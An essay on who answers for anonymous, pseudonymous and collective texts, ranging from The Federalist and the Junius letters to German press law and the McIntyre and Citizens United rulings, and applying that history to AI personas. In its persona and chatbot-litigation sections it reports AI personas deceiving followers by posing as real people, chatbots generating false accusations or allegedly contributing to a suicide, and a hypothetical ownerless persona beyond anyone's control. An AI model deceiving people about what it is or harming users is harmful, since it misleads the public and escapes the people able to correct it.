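# Accountability for anonymous, pseudonymous and collective influence, from printed pamphlets to AI personas

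## Who can be held to account for what a text does

The American politicians Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay signed the 85 essays of *The Federalist* as "Publius". The essays came out in New York between October 1787 and May 1788 and urged the people of the state to ratify the new United States Constitution. They soon became a textbook of political science, but most of their first readers did not know who had written them. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *An Introduction to The Federalist* (2023) finds only two newspaper items from those months that hinted at Hamilton.

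When a text misleads people, ruins a reputation or tips a vote, people will want to question whoever is responsible, but a pseudonymous text like *The Federalist* does not identify anyone to question. Societies have responded by holding printers responsible, requiring authors to give their names, tracking authors down, and sometimes judging the argument without regard to who wrote it. The problem has returned with AI personas, which are named characters with recognisable voices whose words an AI model produces. Some have millions of followers, and it can be far from obvious who, if anyone, is responsible for them.

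### Anonymous, pseudonymous, collective

*The Federalist* contains an example of each kind of hidden authorship. Hamilton was an anonymous author, one whose work carries no name, when he left his preface to the first collected volume unsigned. He was a pseudonymous author, one who publishes under an invented name once or for years, when he wrote essays as Publius. Publius was also a collective author, meaning several people who publish under one name or one institutional voice, because three men shared the name.

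Paterson (2020), in *Sincerely, Anonymous*, says speech is anonymised when someone deliberately prevents the audience from identifying the speaker. A pen name does this only partly. Unlike with unsigned texts, readers can connect the works published under it to each other, but they can't connect them to the rest of the writer's life. Someone who disliked the tenth essay by Publius, which Madison wrote, could hold it against the eleventh, which a different man wrote, but not against Madison's conduct in Congress. Paterson also distinguishes pseudonyms that are obviously invented from those that pass for real names. Readers could tell that "Publius" was a pseudonym, as were the "Cato" and "Brutus" of the same years, and could discount what they read accordingly. "George Eliot" sounded like an ordinary man's name, so readers of Mary Ann Evans's novels had no cue that anyone was hiding their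 identity.

The shared signature also hid disagreement. Jay fell ill early and contributed five essays. Hamilton wrote about fifty and Madison at least fourteen, with some fifteen in dispute, which statisticians later tried to assign. Up to four essays appeared each week, and the printer was often setting the start of one in type while its author was still writing the end. Hamilton and Madison at first showed each other their drafts, but they stopped for lack of time and also, by Madison's account, because their political theories were known to differ and neither wished to endorse all the other's doctrines. When Madison gave Jefferson the three names in a partly coded letter of 10 August 1788, *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, he added that the writers "are not mutually answerable for all the ideas of each other". Newspaper readers could not have known that. Even Jefferson, who had the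 names, guessed badly at who had written what. In *The Correspondence of Thomas Jefferson*, he declared himself satisfied that one of the three had written nothing and another not much, and he suspected that in places the author was defending opinions he did not hold.

Some people knew more than others about who Publius was. Hamilton sent George Washington the first essay within three days of its publication and implied that it was his. In his November letter *To George Washington*, Madison admitted a connection with the series and suggested passing the papers to someone in Richmond who would reprint them. He told the governor of Virginia, Edmund Randolph, that he had written a few numbers and was not at liberty to say much more. Gossip spread, and by March 1788 Henry Knox could report all three writers' names to Washington as the general conjecture. The printers probably had more direct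 knowledge, because Hamilton used his influence to get the series into three of the other four New York papers, according to Wake Forest University's ZSR Library, and paid more than half the cost of printing the collected volumes.

Whether an author is anonymous depends on the observer. Moore's *Anonymity, Pseudonymity and Deliberation* distinguishes traceability (whether an observer can link the words to a real person), durability (whether the identity lasts long enough for others to recognise it) and connectedness (whether the words follow the speaker into the rest of life). A printer could trace Publius, and the pseudonym lasted seven months, but ordinary readers could not connect it to the rest of anyone's life. Moore argues that durability alone supports a limited kind of accountability within a discussion, because other participants can demand reasons from someone who keeps the same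 pseudonym. Holding someone to account for a vote or another political act also requires connectedness.

### What accountability requires

People often use "accountability" as a loose word of praise. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) criticises this looseness and defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. The consequences may be a fine or publicity bad enough to end a career. Bovens requires only that they be possible, since without that possibility the actor is merely supplying information. Openness is not enough either, because a person can publish everything without any particular forum examining it.

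Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, finds the same parts in Magna Carta, the charter that English barons forced on their king in 1215. The barons were to elect twenty-five from among themselves as the forum. Any four of the twenty-five could take a grievance to the king and demand redress, backed by military force.

Bovens had European officials in mind, and his scheme fits authors imperfectly. A minister must appear before parliament, but a novelist owes readers no explanation, and a columnist can leave every letter unanswered. By this standard, authors are at best weakly accountable to the general public. They are more strongly accountable to particular forums, such as an editor who can refuse their next piece or a court that can hear a libel claim. A name on a text therefore settles little unless it leads some forum to a person whom the forum can oblige to respond. A plausible but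 untraceable "Jane Smith" on a web page helps an injured reader less than "Publius" helped anyone who could put pressure on his printer.

### Four questions

Four questions test whether anyone can be held to account for a text. Can anyone find a person or organisation behind it? Can anyone make them explain? Do they have something to lose? Would losing it change what the source says next? The first three questions come from Bovens's definition. The fourth owes more to Kun, who treats rewards and punishments as tools for steering later conduct and therefore ends his scheme for AI with a separate step, updating the system.

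The author of a signed column in a daily newspaper is easy to find. Her editor can demand her notes, and a court can demand her testimony. The fear of losing her salary and reputation shapes what she writes before anyone complains. If the paper dismisses her, the column stops, but a columnist with a following can start again elsewhere the same week, and then only her own subscribers can punish her.

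Publius was harder to hold to account, though not in every respect. The public could not find him, but a printer probably could. Nobody could compel him to explain himself, even when opponents accused him of wilfully pretending that they wanted to split the country into separate confederacies. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution agrees that he misrepresented them on purpose. The men behind the name had plenty to lose. Hamilton and Madison both sat in Congress, and one hostile newspaper anecdote pictured Publius as a man "who pants for a fat office under the new system of government". But a reader who caught Publius in a falsehood could damage only the pseudonym's reputation. That still mattered while the series ran, since each new essay relied on the trust that earlier ones had won. It stopped mattering after the summer of 1788, when New York had ratified and no more essays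 were to come.

### Who stands behind an AI persona

With an AI persona, there are more candidates for blame than there were with a pamphlet. The developer is the organisation that trained the model. The operator set up the persona, wrote its instructions and keeps it running. The platform is the service on which it publishes or talks to people. The persona is the character the audience meets. One firm may fill several of these roles, or two parties may share one. On Character.AI, according to Contrary Research, members of the public create and customise chatbots called "Characters", and the company runs the service that hosts them. If one of these characters gives somebody dangerous advice, the user who wrote it and the company that keeps it running can each blame the other.

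In a large organisation, outsiders can rarely tell who contributed what, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands. He lists four ways around it: hold the whole organisation to account, or its head, or any member who can be reached, or each person for their own share. All four require an organisation with known members. But the developer, operator and platform behind an AI persona may be strangers in different countries, connected only by terms of service.

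The four questions also apply differently to a persona than to a pen name. Nobody could question Publius in person, but anyone can ask a chatbot to justify a statement and get an answer at once. That answer is further output from the same system, and nothing happens to the character if it is poor. Kun adds that bots posing as human users give false answers about who is acting and why, and he would have the forum question the people who develop or run the system. On the question of what comes next, though, a persona can do better than a human author. A developer can retrain the model, or an operator can rewrite the instructions, and the character's behavior can change quickly even though it had nothing to lose. This requires a developer or operator who is willing to make the change, or someone else with the power to compel them.

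AI already reaches very large audiences. The printers of *The Federalist* made 500 copies of each volume, whereas OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT had 900 million weekly active users in early 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companions, Video Generators and Coding Tools Spawn a New App Boom*. Social media characters have smaller audiences, but these are growing fast. Qué!'s *Instagram se llena de influencers creados con IA* (2026) described a wave of AI-made influencers that October, all with the same bowl-cut fringe, who had gathered millions of followers. Such characters are hard to count because AI may supply the face, the words or both. Durante (2026), in *The influencers with millions of followers who don't actually exist*, explains that Lil Miquela, a computer-generated character with 2.5 million Instagram followers, has tech-company backing, but people may well write her lines. Conversely,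 Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, reported on "ghost creators", human actors working with AI-written material, whose nearly identical videos attacking Democrats reached millions of viewers.

Accountability depends more on who controls a persona than on the size of its audience. ChatGPT is a company-run persona. OpenAI trained the model, operates the chatbot and owns the service, so a regulator or an injured user knows which company to contact or sue, and that company has a great deal to lose. The difficulty in this case is getting a large company to explain one answer among billions.

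A platform can remove an anonymous persona without the public learning who ran it. "Jessica Foster" looked like an American soldier who supported Donald Trump, and her Instagram account reached a million followers. Politis' *AI-Generated 'MAGA Soldier' Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed* recounts that a newspaper then looked for her service record and found none. The account had been steering its followers to paid subscription sites. AI made the pictures, and a person may have written the captions, but the operator is hidden either way. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found thousands of commenters under accounts of this type who seemed to think the women were real. Meta, which owns Instagram, confirmed that it had removed the account. According to Net Influencer, the creator's identity remained unknown, which leaves that person free to create another persona.

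An ownerless persona has no living or findable controller. Pure examples are hard to find, and the nearest is Jean Philanthrope, an AI-made boxer whose first video appeared on 17 September 2026. Fortin (2026), in *Influenceurs IA*, reports that he drew six million views in four days and values the cryptocurrency token launched in his name at 12 million dollars. Toggweiler (2026), in *Das Phänomen Jean Philanthrope ist Abzocke*, writes that the figure existed to promote the token, and compares what followed to the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, who cannot get rid of the spirits he has called up. But even if his maker lost control, someone still made him and launched the token. A fully ownerless persona might be a program that runs on rented servers, pays its bills from a cryptocurrency wallet and goes on posting after the only person with the password has died. Nobody would be left to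 question or punish. The platform could still close the account, and the developer could still cut off the model unless the program ran on its own copy of an open model.

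## The arguments for and against speaking without a name

### Rousseau signed and Voltaire denied

The eighteenth-century writers Jean-Jacques Rousseau and Voltaire disagreed about whether authors should sign their work. In the preface to his novel *Julie* (1761), Rousseau wrote that every honest man should acknowledge the books he publishes, and that he had put his name on this one "not to appropriate it, but to answer for it". Voltaire published his most dangerous works unsigned or under invented names and denied writing them when asked. He passed off *Candide* (1759) as a translation from the German of a Doctor Ralph. When his *Philosophical Dictionary* came out in 1764, he asked the mathematician Jean d'Alembert to warn him of the slightest danger, so that he could disown the book in the newspapers "with my usual candour and innocence".

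Rousseau lost his home because he signed a book. *Émile*, his treatise on education, appeared in May 1762 with his name and "Citizen of Geneva" on the title page. Its long defence of natural religion offended both Catholics and Calvinists. On 9 June the Parlement of Paris, the city's high court, condemned the book and issued a warrant for his arrest. The prosecutor argued that an author who had not been afraid to name himself should be pursued as quickly as possible. Friends warned Rousseau, and he fled that afternoon. Geneva then condemned *Émile* along with *The Social Contract* and ordered his arrest if he came back. Bern expelled him from its territory. He settled in a village under Prussian protection, but left in 1765 after people threw stones at his house.

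Rousseau had offered to answer for his books, and the authorities held him responsible for them. In *Letters Written from the Mountain* (1764), he complained that magistrates burned unsigned books but left their authors alone, even when everybody knew who they were. He wrote that the same man, before the same magistrate, would be the author at supper but not in court.

The same book named Voltaire as the author of the *Sermon of the Fifty*, an unsigned attack on Christianity. Voltaire replied within weeks with *Sentiment des citoyens* ("The Feeling of the Citizens"), an unsigned eight-page pamphlet in the voice of an indignant Genevan. He accused Rousseau of abandoning his children at the door of a foundling hospital, mocked his illnesses and hinted that sedition deserved death. Rousseau blamed a Genevan pastor, Jacob Vernes, and had the pamphlet reprinted in Paris with notes that pointed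 to Vernes. Vernes denied writing it, but Rousseau continued to suspect him.

The accusation about the children was largely true. Rousseau had sent five infants to the Paris foundling hospital, and readers of his famous book on raising children had some reason to want to know. But Voltaire risked nothing by publishing it anonymously, and an innocent man took the blame.

Other people could also suffer when Voltaire hid his authorship. In July 1766 executioners at Abbeville beheaded a twenty-year-old nobleman, the chevalier de La Barre, for impiety, and burned his copy of the *Philosophical Dictionary* with his body. Voltaire then published an account of the case under a lawyer's name.

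### The case for leaving the name off

The arguments for unsigned speech apply in different circumstances. The most familiar is that it protects people from reprisal. In 1958 the U.S. Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership lists of the state branch of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. Forestal and Philips (2020), in *The Masked Demos*, call this the "protective function" of anonymity, which lets people who would otherwise keep quiet join in public life. The argument is strong where the danger is real, but a writer who faces no danger can't rely on it. It also justifies hiding only from those who might retaliate, which may not be everyone.

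A writer in no danger may still want readers to judge the argument and not the person making it. Someone whose neighbours dislike them may get a fairer reading by leaving their name off. Law professors mark examination papers without knowing who wrote them, for much the same reason. But readers can only judge an argument without knowing the writer if its steps are on the page. If a leaflet reports that a school superintendent took a bribe, its value depends on how the writer found out.

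Anonymity can also win a hearing for people whom readers would dismiss because of their rank, sex or origin. Christoph Martin Wieland, who edited a German Enlightenment magazine, defended unsigned articles on this ground in 1773. In a passage Moore quotes in *Anonymity, Pseudonymity and Deliberation*, he wrote that even "the most nameless son of this earth" was entitled to a hearing on equal terms with an academy's president if his remark was clever. But anonymity helps the individual more than the group, as George Eliot's novels did nothing to change readers' opinion of women writers while they took her for a man.

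The remaining argument concerns the audience. Readers can learn from a text no matter who wrote it, so suppressing it harms them as well as the author. This argument applies even if the author is unsympathetic, and it might apply even if the author is not human.

### The case against

Critics answer that anonymity deprives readers of evidence about the writer's motive. A leaflet against a school tax reads differently coming from a parent than from the owner of forty rental houses. The philosopher John Stuart Mill opposed even the secret ballot for a related reason. As Moore explains, Mill thought that people who had to act in the open would favour actions they could give a decent account of.

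The other complaint is that anonymity makes wrongdoing easier to get away with. Yik Yak, an app launched in 2013, let students post unsigned messages that only people nearby could read. It became notorious for racist abuse, bullying and threats, and 72 social justice organisations complained to federal civil rights officials. It closed in 2017. Forestal and Philips accept that much of what appeared there was vile, but they point out that students also used it to talk about mental health and argue over what their campuses were like. They think anonymity also has an "associational function" because it helps people form a group and discover shared concerns. Their other example is Publius, the shared name of three writers who gave up individual credit to argue for one cause.

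The two complaints call for different remedies. If the public lacks evidence of a speaker's motive, it needs to know who is speaking, or at least who is paying. If wrongdoing goes unpunished, it may be enough for a printer, a platform or a court to be able to find the author without naming them publicly. Much of the legal argument over unsigned speech depends on which problem the government is trying to solve.

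### An unsigned leaflet in Ohio

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). On 27 April 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets opposing a proposed school tax at a public meeting in a middle school in Westerville, Ohio. She had written them on her home computer and paid a printer for extra copies. Some carried her name, while others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Nobody suggested that anything in them was false. A school district official who supported the tax told her that unsigned leaflets broke Ohio's election law, but she handed out more the next evening. Five months after the tax passed on its third vote, the same official filed a complaint, and the state elections commission fined her 100 dollars. She died during the case, and her executor continued it.

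Seven of the nine justices sided with her. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for six of them, treated an author's decision to leave off her name like any other decision about what to include or omit. Since the leaflet was political speech at election time, Ohio needed an overriding reason for its rule and had to draw the rule narrowly. Ohio argued first that voters need information, but Stevens replied that the name of a private citizen unknown to readers tells them little. Ohio also argued that the rule helped to prevent fraud and libel. Stevens took this more seriously, but he noted that Ohio already punished false campaign statements directly, and that the signing rule also caught truthful leaflets, leaflets about tax votes with no candidate to libel, and leaflets handed out months before an election. He added that a determined liar could print a false name. He left room for a narrower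 identification rule, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote separately to stress that "larger circumstances" might justify one.

Justice Clarence Thomas agreed with the result but thought the majority should have asked whether Americans of the founding period believed that freedom of the press covered unsigned speech, rather than whether such speech was valuable. His evidence included a dispute in Congress in 1779 over an article that accused members of fraud, which the physician Benjamin Rush had signed "Leonidas". One delegate moved to summon the printer, but others objected in the name of press freedom and the motion was not adopted. A few years later the governor of New Jersey, William Livingston, wrote newspaper attacks as "Scipio". When an official he had accused demanded his real name, Livingston asked whether a man in a free country had to send in a copy of his baptismal record. Thomas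 also relied on the protests in 1787 when two Boston newspapers asked opponents of the Constitution for their names.

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissented. He accepted that the founders often wrote under false names, but argued that a common practice is not necessarily a right and that none of Thomas's examples involved a government rule for elections. Every state except California had a law of this kind, the earliest dating from 1890. Scalia argued that people who must sign are less likely to lie, and that officials can spot a missing name at once, whereas proving a falsehood takes time. He thought signing also discourages innuendo and personal abuse that no law can forbid. He worried too that people would circulate a tasteless attack on their own candidate and let the other side take the blame. Anyone with a real fear of threats or harassment could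 ask for an exemption, he argued, but McIntyre had shown no such fear and had meant to sign all the leaflets.

Scalia was probably right that a signing rule is easier to enforce. But in this case a political opponent used it against a truthful woman he had no trouble finding. Neither side had measured whether signing rules reduce lying, so both relied on their own sense of how people behave.

### Why political funders must still give their names

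Fifteen years later the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. Federal Election Comm'n* (2010). Citizens United, a conservative non-profit group, had made a film attacking Hillary Clinton, then a candidate for president, and wanted to advertise it on television. Five justices struck down the ban on corporate spending on elections. The court also upheld two transparency rules that the group had challenged. One required a broadcast advertisement to show in writing, for at least four seconds, who was responsible for it. The other required anyone who spent more than 10,000 dollars a year on such broadcasts to file a report that named certain contributors.

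Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that these rules don't stop anyone from speaking or limit spending, so they need a weaker justification than a ban does. Voters' interest in knowing who is speaking about a candidate shortly before an election was enough on its own. Earlier cases had shown the need for disclosure, because groups had run election advertisements under "dubious and misleading names". Shareholders could also use the information to check whether their company's political speech served its business. A group could still win an exemption if it showed a reasonable probability that its donors would face threats or reprisals, but Citizens United had disclosed its donors for years and could not point to any harassment.

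This is more consistent with *McIntyre* than it may seem, because Stevens had already distinguished a leaflet, which expresses its author's thoughts, from a report of money spent, which reveals much less about a person and tells voters to whom a politician may owe favours. Thomas was the only justice who would have struck down the disclosure rules too, and he cited the harassment of donors to a 2008 California referendum against same-sex marriage. In *The Second Part of the Citizens United Decision*, the Campaign Legal Center notes that the other eight justices supported disclosure, but complains that voters still were not told who had paid for tens of millions of dollars of television advertising.

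Asenbaum (2018), in *Anonymity and Democracy*, points out a similar pattern in American politics, where voting became secret while campaign funding became more public. For about a century, Americans voted by voice, by raised hands or with coloured party ballots, so parties could reward or threaten them. The secret ballot ended that in the late nineteenth century. Donors could give in secret until the late twentieth century, when the law began to require the publication of larger gifts. A plausible reason for the difference is that voters needed protection from powerful people, while large donors were likely to be powerful themselves.

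Asenbaum thinks people who become anonymous conceal part of their legal or bodily identity but also create a new one to use in public. When members of the Russian group Pussy Riot went to prison for a protest in a Moscow cathedral in 2012, for example, supporters elsewhere put on the same bright balaclavas. Asenbaum derives three pairs of opposed freedoms from these two effects. Anonymity can include people or help to exclude them, support subversion or submission, and allow honesty or deception. Which freedom in each pair prevails depends partly on the speaker's power and on who knows what about whom.

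A new name does not always make people talk more freely. Moore retells Wolfgang Leonhard's memory of a school in wartime Russia where foreign communists had to use false names. Leonhard met a boy he knew, who chatted eagerly until he remembered the rule, gave his party name and began to weigh every word. Moore argues more broadly that requiring real names on a website may reduce abuse but also exposes people to pressure from family and colleagues, and some evidence suggests that fewer people take part.

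### Is a chatbot's output speech?

All of this assumes that a person is speaking. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) tested that assumption. Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI after her fourteen-year-old son, Sewell, killed himself. He had spent long periods talking to its chatbots, including one based on *Game of Thrones*. The company asked the federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit on free-speech grounds. Courthouse News reports that the company cited earlier suits blaming suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and the game Dungeons & Dragons, and argued that "the medium makes no difference".

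The company relied on its users' right to hear the chatbots, rather than any right of the chatbots' own. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed it to make that argument, much as courts have let a beer seller defend its customers' rights. But the users' right would only help if the output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage". The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in a 2024 social media case. Barrett thought that an algorithm carrying out its owner's decision to exclude a message expresses the owner's view, but she doubted that this is still true when the owner leaves the judgement to an AI model.

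Garcia's lawyers also compared the chatbot to Blackie, a cat whose owners exhibited him as able to talk. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* recounts that an appeals court declined to hear a claim about Blackie's free speech because he was not a person. Garcia argued that the same reasoning applies to a chatbot, since no person means the words it produces. The comparison shows that a chatbot has no rights of its own, but it does not settle whether its users have a right to read what it produces.

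Conway also distinguished what the characters wrote from how the company built the app. Garcia's product liability claims could proceed so far as they concerned design, such as the failure to check users' ages. This distinction between content and design may matter more than the one about speech, because a court could protect everything a chatbot writes and still hold its maker liable for giving children unrestricted access to it.

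Critics thought Conway had avoided the question. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, notes her evident discomfort and finds the defence odd, because the company's own role under the First Amendment is unclear if it does not claim to be the publisher. The company asked permission for an immediate appeal, and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, supported the request. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) describes AI as a widespread tool for communicating and finding information, and argues that its output is expressive. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle, so her case left the question open.

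Other courts have approached the question differently. A Georgia state court suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* In that case, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for libel over a false accusation of embezzlement generated by ChatGPT, and OpenAI won. In July 2026, Google failed to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements generated by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan a shooting at Florida State University has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not shield OpenAI.

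Libel law is particularly hard to apply to chatbots. American public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. A model's state of mind doesn't count, so the plaintiff must prove actual malice by people at the company. Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, calls Starbuck's theory for proving it "sensational" and asks what happens when a chatbot's statements allegedly incriminate its maker. Such statements are weak evidence, because a system that invented the accusation against the plaintiff could also have invented the one against its maker.

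The wider debate is partly about which danger to fear more. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, argues that chatbots increasingly cause real harm and that courts should hold the companies behind them responsible. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, fears a government that can decide what an AI may say. Becca Branum, a free-speech lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, says that without protection, a government could order chatbots to recognise only two genders. The two fears are easier to reconcile than the lawsuits suggest, because the United States strongly protects human speech and still allows people to sue each other for libel.

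### Which arguments carry over to an AI persona

The argument that anonymity protects speakers from reprisal also applies to some people who run AI personas. After Venezuela's disputed presidential election in 2024, the journalism organisation Connectas used two computer-generated presenters, "El Pana" and "La Chica", to read the news so that reporters who feared arrest did not have to appear. Those reporters had as good a reason to hide as any pamphleteer. The hidden operator of "Jessica Foster", an invented soldier used to steer followers to paid subscriptions, has a much weaker one. Scalia's proposed exemption would separate the two cases, but an operator who asks for it has to trust an official with the facts, and the Venezuelan reporters were hiding from officials. The argument does not apply to a company-run persona, because the public already knows which firm is behind it.

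The argument for judging words apart from the speaker applies poorly to personas, because a persona usually adds an identity designed to win trust, whereas an unsigned examination paper removes the student's identity. Foster's followers, for example, trusted a soldier who did not exist. A chatbot that plainly presents itself as AI and explains its reasoning is closer to the unsigned paper, though readers may still trust or distrust it just because it is a machine.

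Personas also do little to support Wieland's argument about the nameless son. Someone whom others would ignore could speak through one, perhaps in better prose than their own. But Wieland claimed that each person has an equal right to speak, and an operator with money can run hundreds of personas that appear to be separate people. McIntyre, by contrast, had only her son and a friend to help her put leaflets on windscreens. The critics' complaints are stronger when one operator can pose as a crowd, because readers misjudge how many people hold a view as well as why they hold it.

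Of the arguments for anonymous speech, the audience's interest applies best to AI personas. People can learn from an AI's explanation of a tax proposal, and Conway accepted that a company may go to court on behalf of users who want to read what its chatbots write. But the same interest persuaded eight justices to make political funders identify themselves. Readers can consistently want a persona to keep publishing and want to know who controls it. They can have both when a company runs the persona, but when the operator is anonymous, they can have both only if someone can find the operator. An ownerless persona has no operator to name, so a court asked to shut it down might have to weigh its readers' wish to keep reading when nobody in the case can answer for what it publishes.

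## When the printer or editor answers for a hidden author

Most unsigned texts reach the public with help from someone who has a fixed address. Governments that could not find an author have often prosecuted whoever printed or sold the work, reasoning that this person could have refused to publish it.

### One letter, three juries

In December 1769 a political writer who signed himself "Junius", and whom nobody has identified for certain, published an open letter to King George III in a London newspaper. Addressing the king this way broke with etiquette and may have been illegal, so Junius framed the letter as the advice he would give if the king asked for a frank opinion. *The Effects of Junius' Letter* (2020), a post on the history blog Boston 1775, reports that Junius sneered at Scots for their supposed disloyalty, defended the radical politician John Wilkes, and warned that a power able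 to rob a subject of his birthright could also rob a king of his crown.

The Attorney-General, William de Grey, could not identify Junius, so he charged people who had printed or sold the letter. He used an "ex officio information", which let him bring a case without first persuading a grand jury that there was enough evidence. The bookseller John Almon went on trial on 2 June 1770 for selling the letter. Lord Mansfield, the Lord Chief Justice, presided. He thought that juries in libel cases should decide only whether the defendant had published the paper and whether its blanks and hints (the letter had "K—" for "King") meant what the prosecution alleged. Judges should decide whether the words were libellous.

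Almon's jury convicted him, though he escaped with little or no punishment. A more independent jury found Henry Sampson Woodfall, whose *Public Advertiser* was Junius's regular newspaper, "guilty of printing and publishing only". This answered Mansfield's question, but the word "only" suggested that the jurors saw no crime. Mansfield ordered a new trial, and Woodfall eventually went free. Another jury acquitted John Miller, the printer of the *London Evening Post*. A "J. Miller", apparently the same man, also made some money from the prosecutions by publishing *The trial of John Almon, bookseller*, the shorthand record of the first case.

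Woodfall did well enough on the first three of the four questions. The government could find him and bring him to court, and he could lose his newspaper and his liberty. But the trial did not change what Junius wrote next, and his letters kept appearing in Woodfall's paper for another year and a half, until January 1772. Lenient juries were probably part of the reason. History Today's *The Letters of Junius* quotes the writer Horace Walpole, who complained that hardly any jury would find even the rankest satire libellous and that printers went further as a result. He thought everyone's good name was "at the mercy of anonymous malice and a mercenary printer".

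The government could not have identified Junius through Woodfall either, if Junius was telling the truth. In the dedication to *The Letters of Junius*, which Woodfall published in 1772, Junius wrote that he alone knew his secret and that it "shall perish with me". He gave Woodfall the copyright, which was some compensation for the risk.

Prosecuting a printer also did not recall the text. The Boston News-Letter, a paper close to the royal authorities, reprinted the letter on 8 February 1770, four months before Almon's trial. An informant for the customs service blamed the letter for a week of broken windows and defaced signs at the shops of merchants who were defying a boycott of British goods. Boston 1775 doubts this, because the boycott was more than a year old and its organisers had declared the importers public enemies before the letter arrived. Even with the right defendant, a court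 would have struggled to show what the letter had caused.

### The German press law of 1874

De Grey had to pick his defendants from the people who had handled the letter. German lawmakers later tried to settle the order of liability in advance. Gerland's 1889 essay *Die strafrechtliche Haftung des verantwortlichen Redakteurs* ("The criminal liability of the responsible editor") traces their method to the sixteenth century, when imperial law let officials arrest the buyers and sellers of forbidden books. The officials questioned them, under torture if necessary, about where each copy had come from until they reached the author. Later governments gave up torture but found no other good way to make printers talk. So they threatened printers and publishers with the punishment for the offence itself, unless they named the author, or whoever had supplied the work, and that person was within reach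 of the local courts. This is cascade liability, a rule that passes liability down a fixed list until the courts can reach someone.

The other half of the German system came from France. A law of 1828 required the company behind a newspaper to name one or more managers to supervise it, and a manager had to sign a copy of every issue for the authorities. If the paper broke the law, the manager was liable even if he had been ill or away, or was a figurehead who could not understand the article. Gerland called this a kind of private censorship. The state had given up its own censors but made newspapers employ someone to do the same work, who faced prison if the paper broke the law.

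The *Imperial Press Law* of 7 May 1874 ended censorship throughout the new German Empire and, in exchange, made sure the police could find somebody after publication. Article 6 required almost everything in print to carry the name and address of its printer. Anything for the book trade also needed its publisher's name, and a work that its author sold directly needed the name of the author or an editor. Business cards, price tags and ballot papers were exempt.

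Article 7 also required any newspaper or magazine that came out at least monthly to name in every issue a responsible editor, who was legally liable for everything in it. A paper could name several if it made clear which part each one covered. Article 8 required the editor to have full civil rights and to live in Germany. In May 1894, for example, the Hamburger Echo, a Social Democratic daily, named E. Heine in Hamburg as its responsible editor. Even when an article in the Echo was unsigned, readers could see who was legally liable for it.

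Article 20 treated the responsible editor of a periodical as the perpetrator of any crime in its pages, unless special circumstances ruled out his guilt. Under Article 21, an editor, publisher, printer or distributor who was not a perpetrator could still be fined up to 1,000 marks or confined for up to a year for negligence. They could avoid punishment by proving that they had taken proper care, or that circumstances had made this impossible. They could also avoid it by showing, before the first judgment, that the author or someone earlier on that list was within reach of a German court.

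Suppose that a Hamburg weekly prints an unsigned article in 1895 that falsely accuses a police inspector of taking bribes. The imprint lists a man called Krause as the responsible editor, and the prosecutor charges him as the perpetrator. Krause replies that he didn't write the article and was on holiday that week. The first defence fails because Article 20 applies to editors whether or not they are authors. As for the second, according to Gerland, the imperial supreme court accepted as excuses only extraordinary circumstances that would have stopped a conscientious editor. A serious illness might qualify, or a typesetter who had secretly changed the text, but an editor who chose to be away was still liable. So was one who couldn't understand the article or even read its language. The court thought that the rule was meant for such cases.

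If Krause had been in hospital with typhoid, the court would not treat him as the perpetrator, but it would ask whether he had arranged for a competent deputy. If he had not, he would be negligent, but he could still go free by naming the author if the author lived in Leipzig. Naming an author who lived in Zurich would not help him, because no German court could try the author there.

The publisher, the printer and the newsagent could all point to Krause, who had to live in Germany for this reason. A pamphlet had no one in Krause's position, so the newsagent would have to point to the printer, the printer to the publisher, and the publisher to the author. If the pamphlet had come over the border in someone's luggage with a false imprint, the newsagent might have nobody to point to, but a bookseller who had received a foreign work through the ordinary book trade was safe. Naming an author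 who had since died still freed everyone else, as long as he had been within reach of a German court when the work came out.

Richard Loening, a law professor at Jena, objected that punishing an editor for someone else's crime violated the basic principles of criminal law. Gerland replied that the state already had special rules for innkeepers and for people who handled explosives. He also pointed out that some editors deliberately left risky articles unread so that they could deny all knowledge of them, and that without a strict rule an editor could publish anything as long as nobody could find the author. His argument is persuasive for an editor who deliberately avoids reading an article, but weaker for one who read it carefully and had no means of knowing that it was false.

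### Belgium's rule and Sweden's

Belgium also had a cascade, but used it to protect the press. Before independence in 1830, its Dutch rulers had prosecuted anyone involved in an offending publication. The constitution of 1831 therefore allowed only one person to be liable for each press offence. If the author was known and lived in Belgium, the publisher, printer and distributor were not liable, however guilty they were themselves, as Gerland notes. Many of his contemporaries praised the rule as a model of wisdom, but he thought only Belgium's history could justify it.

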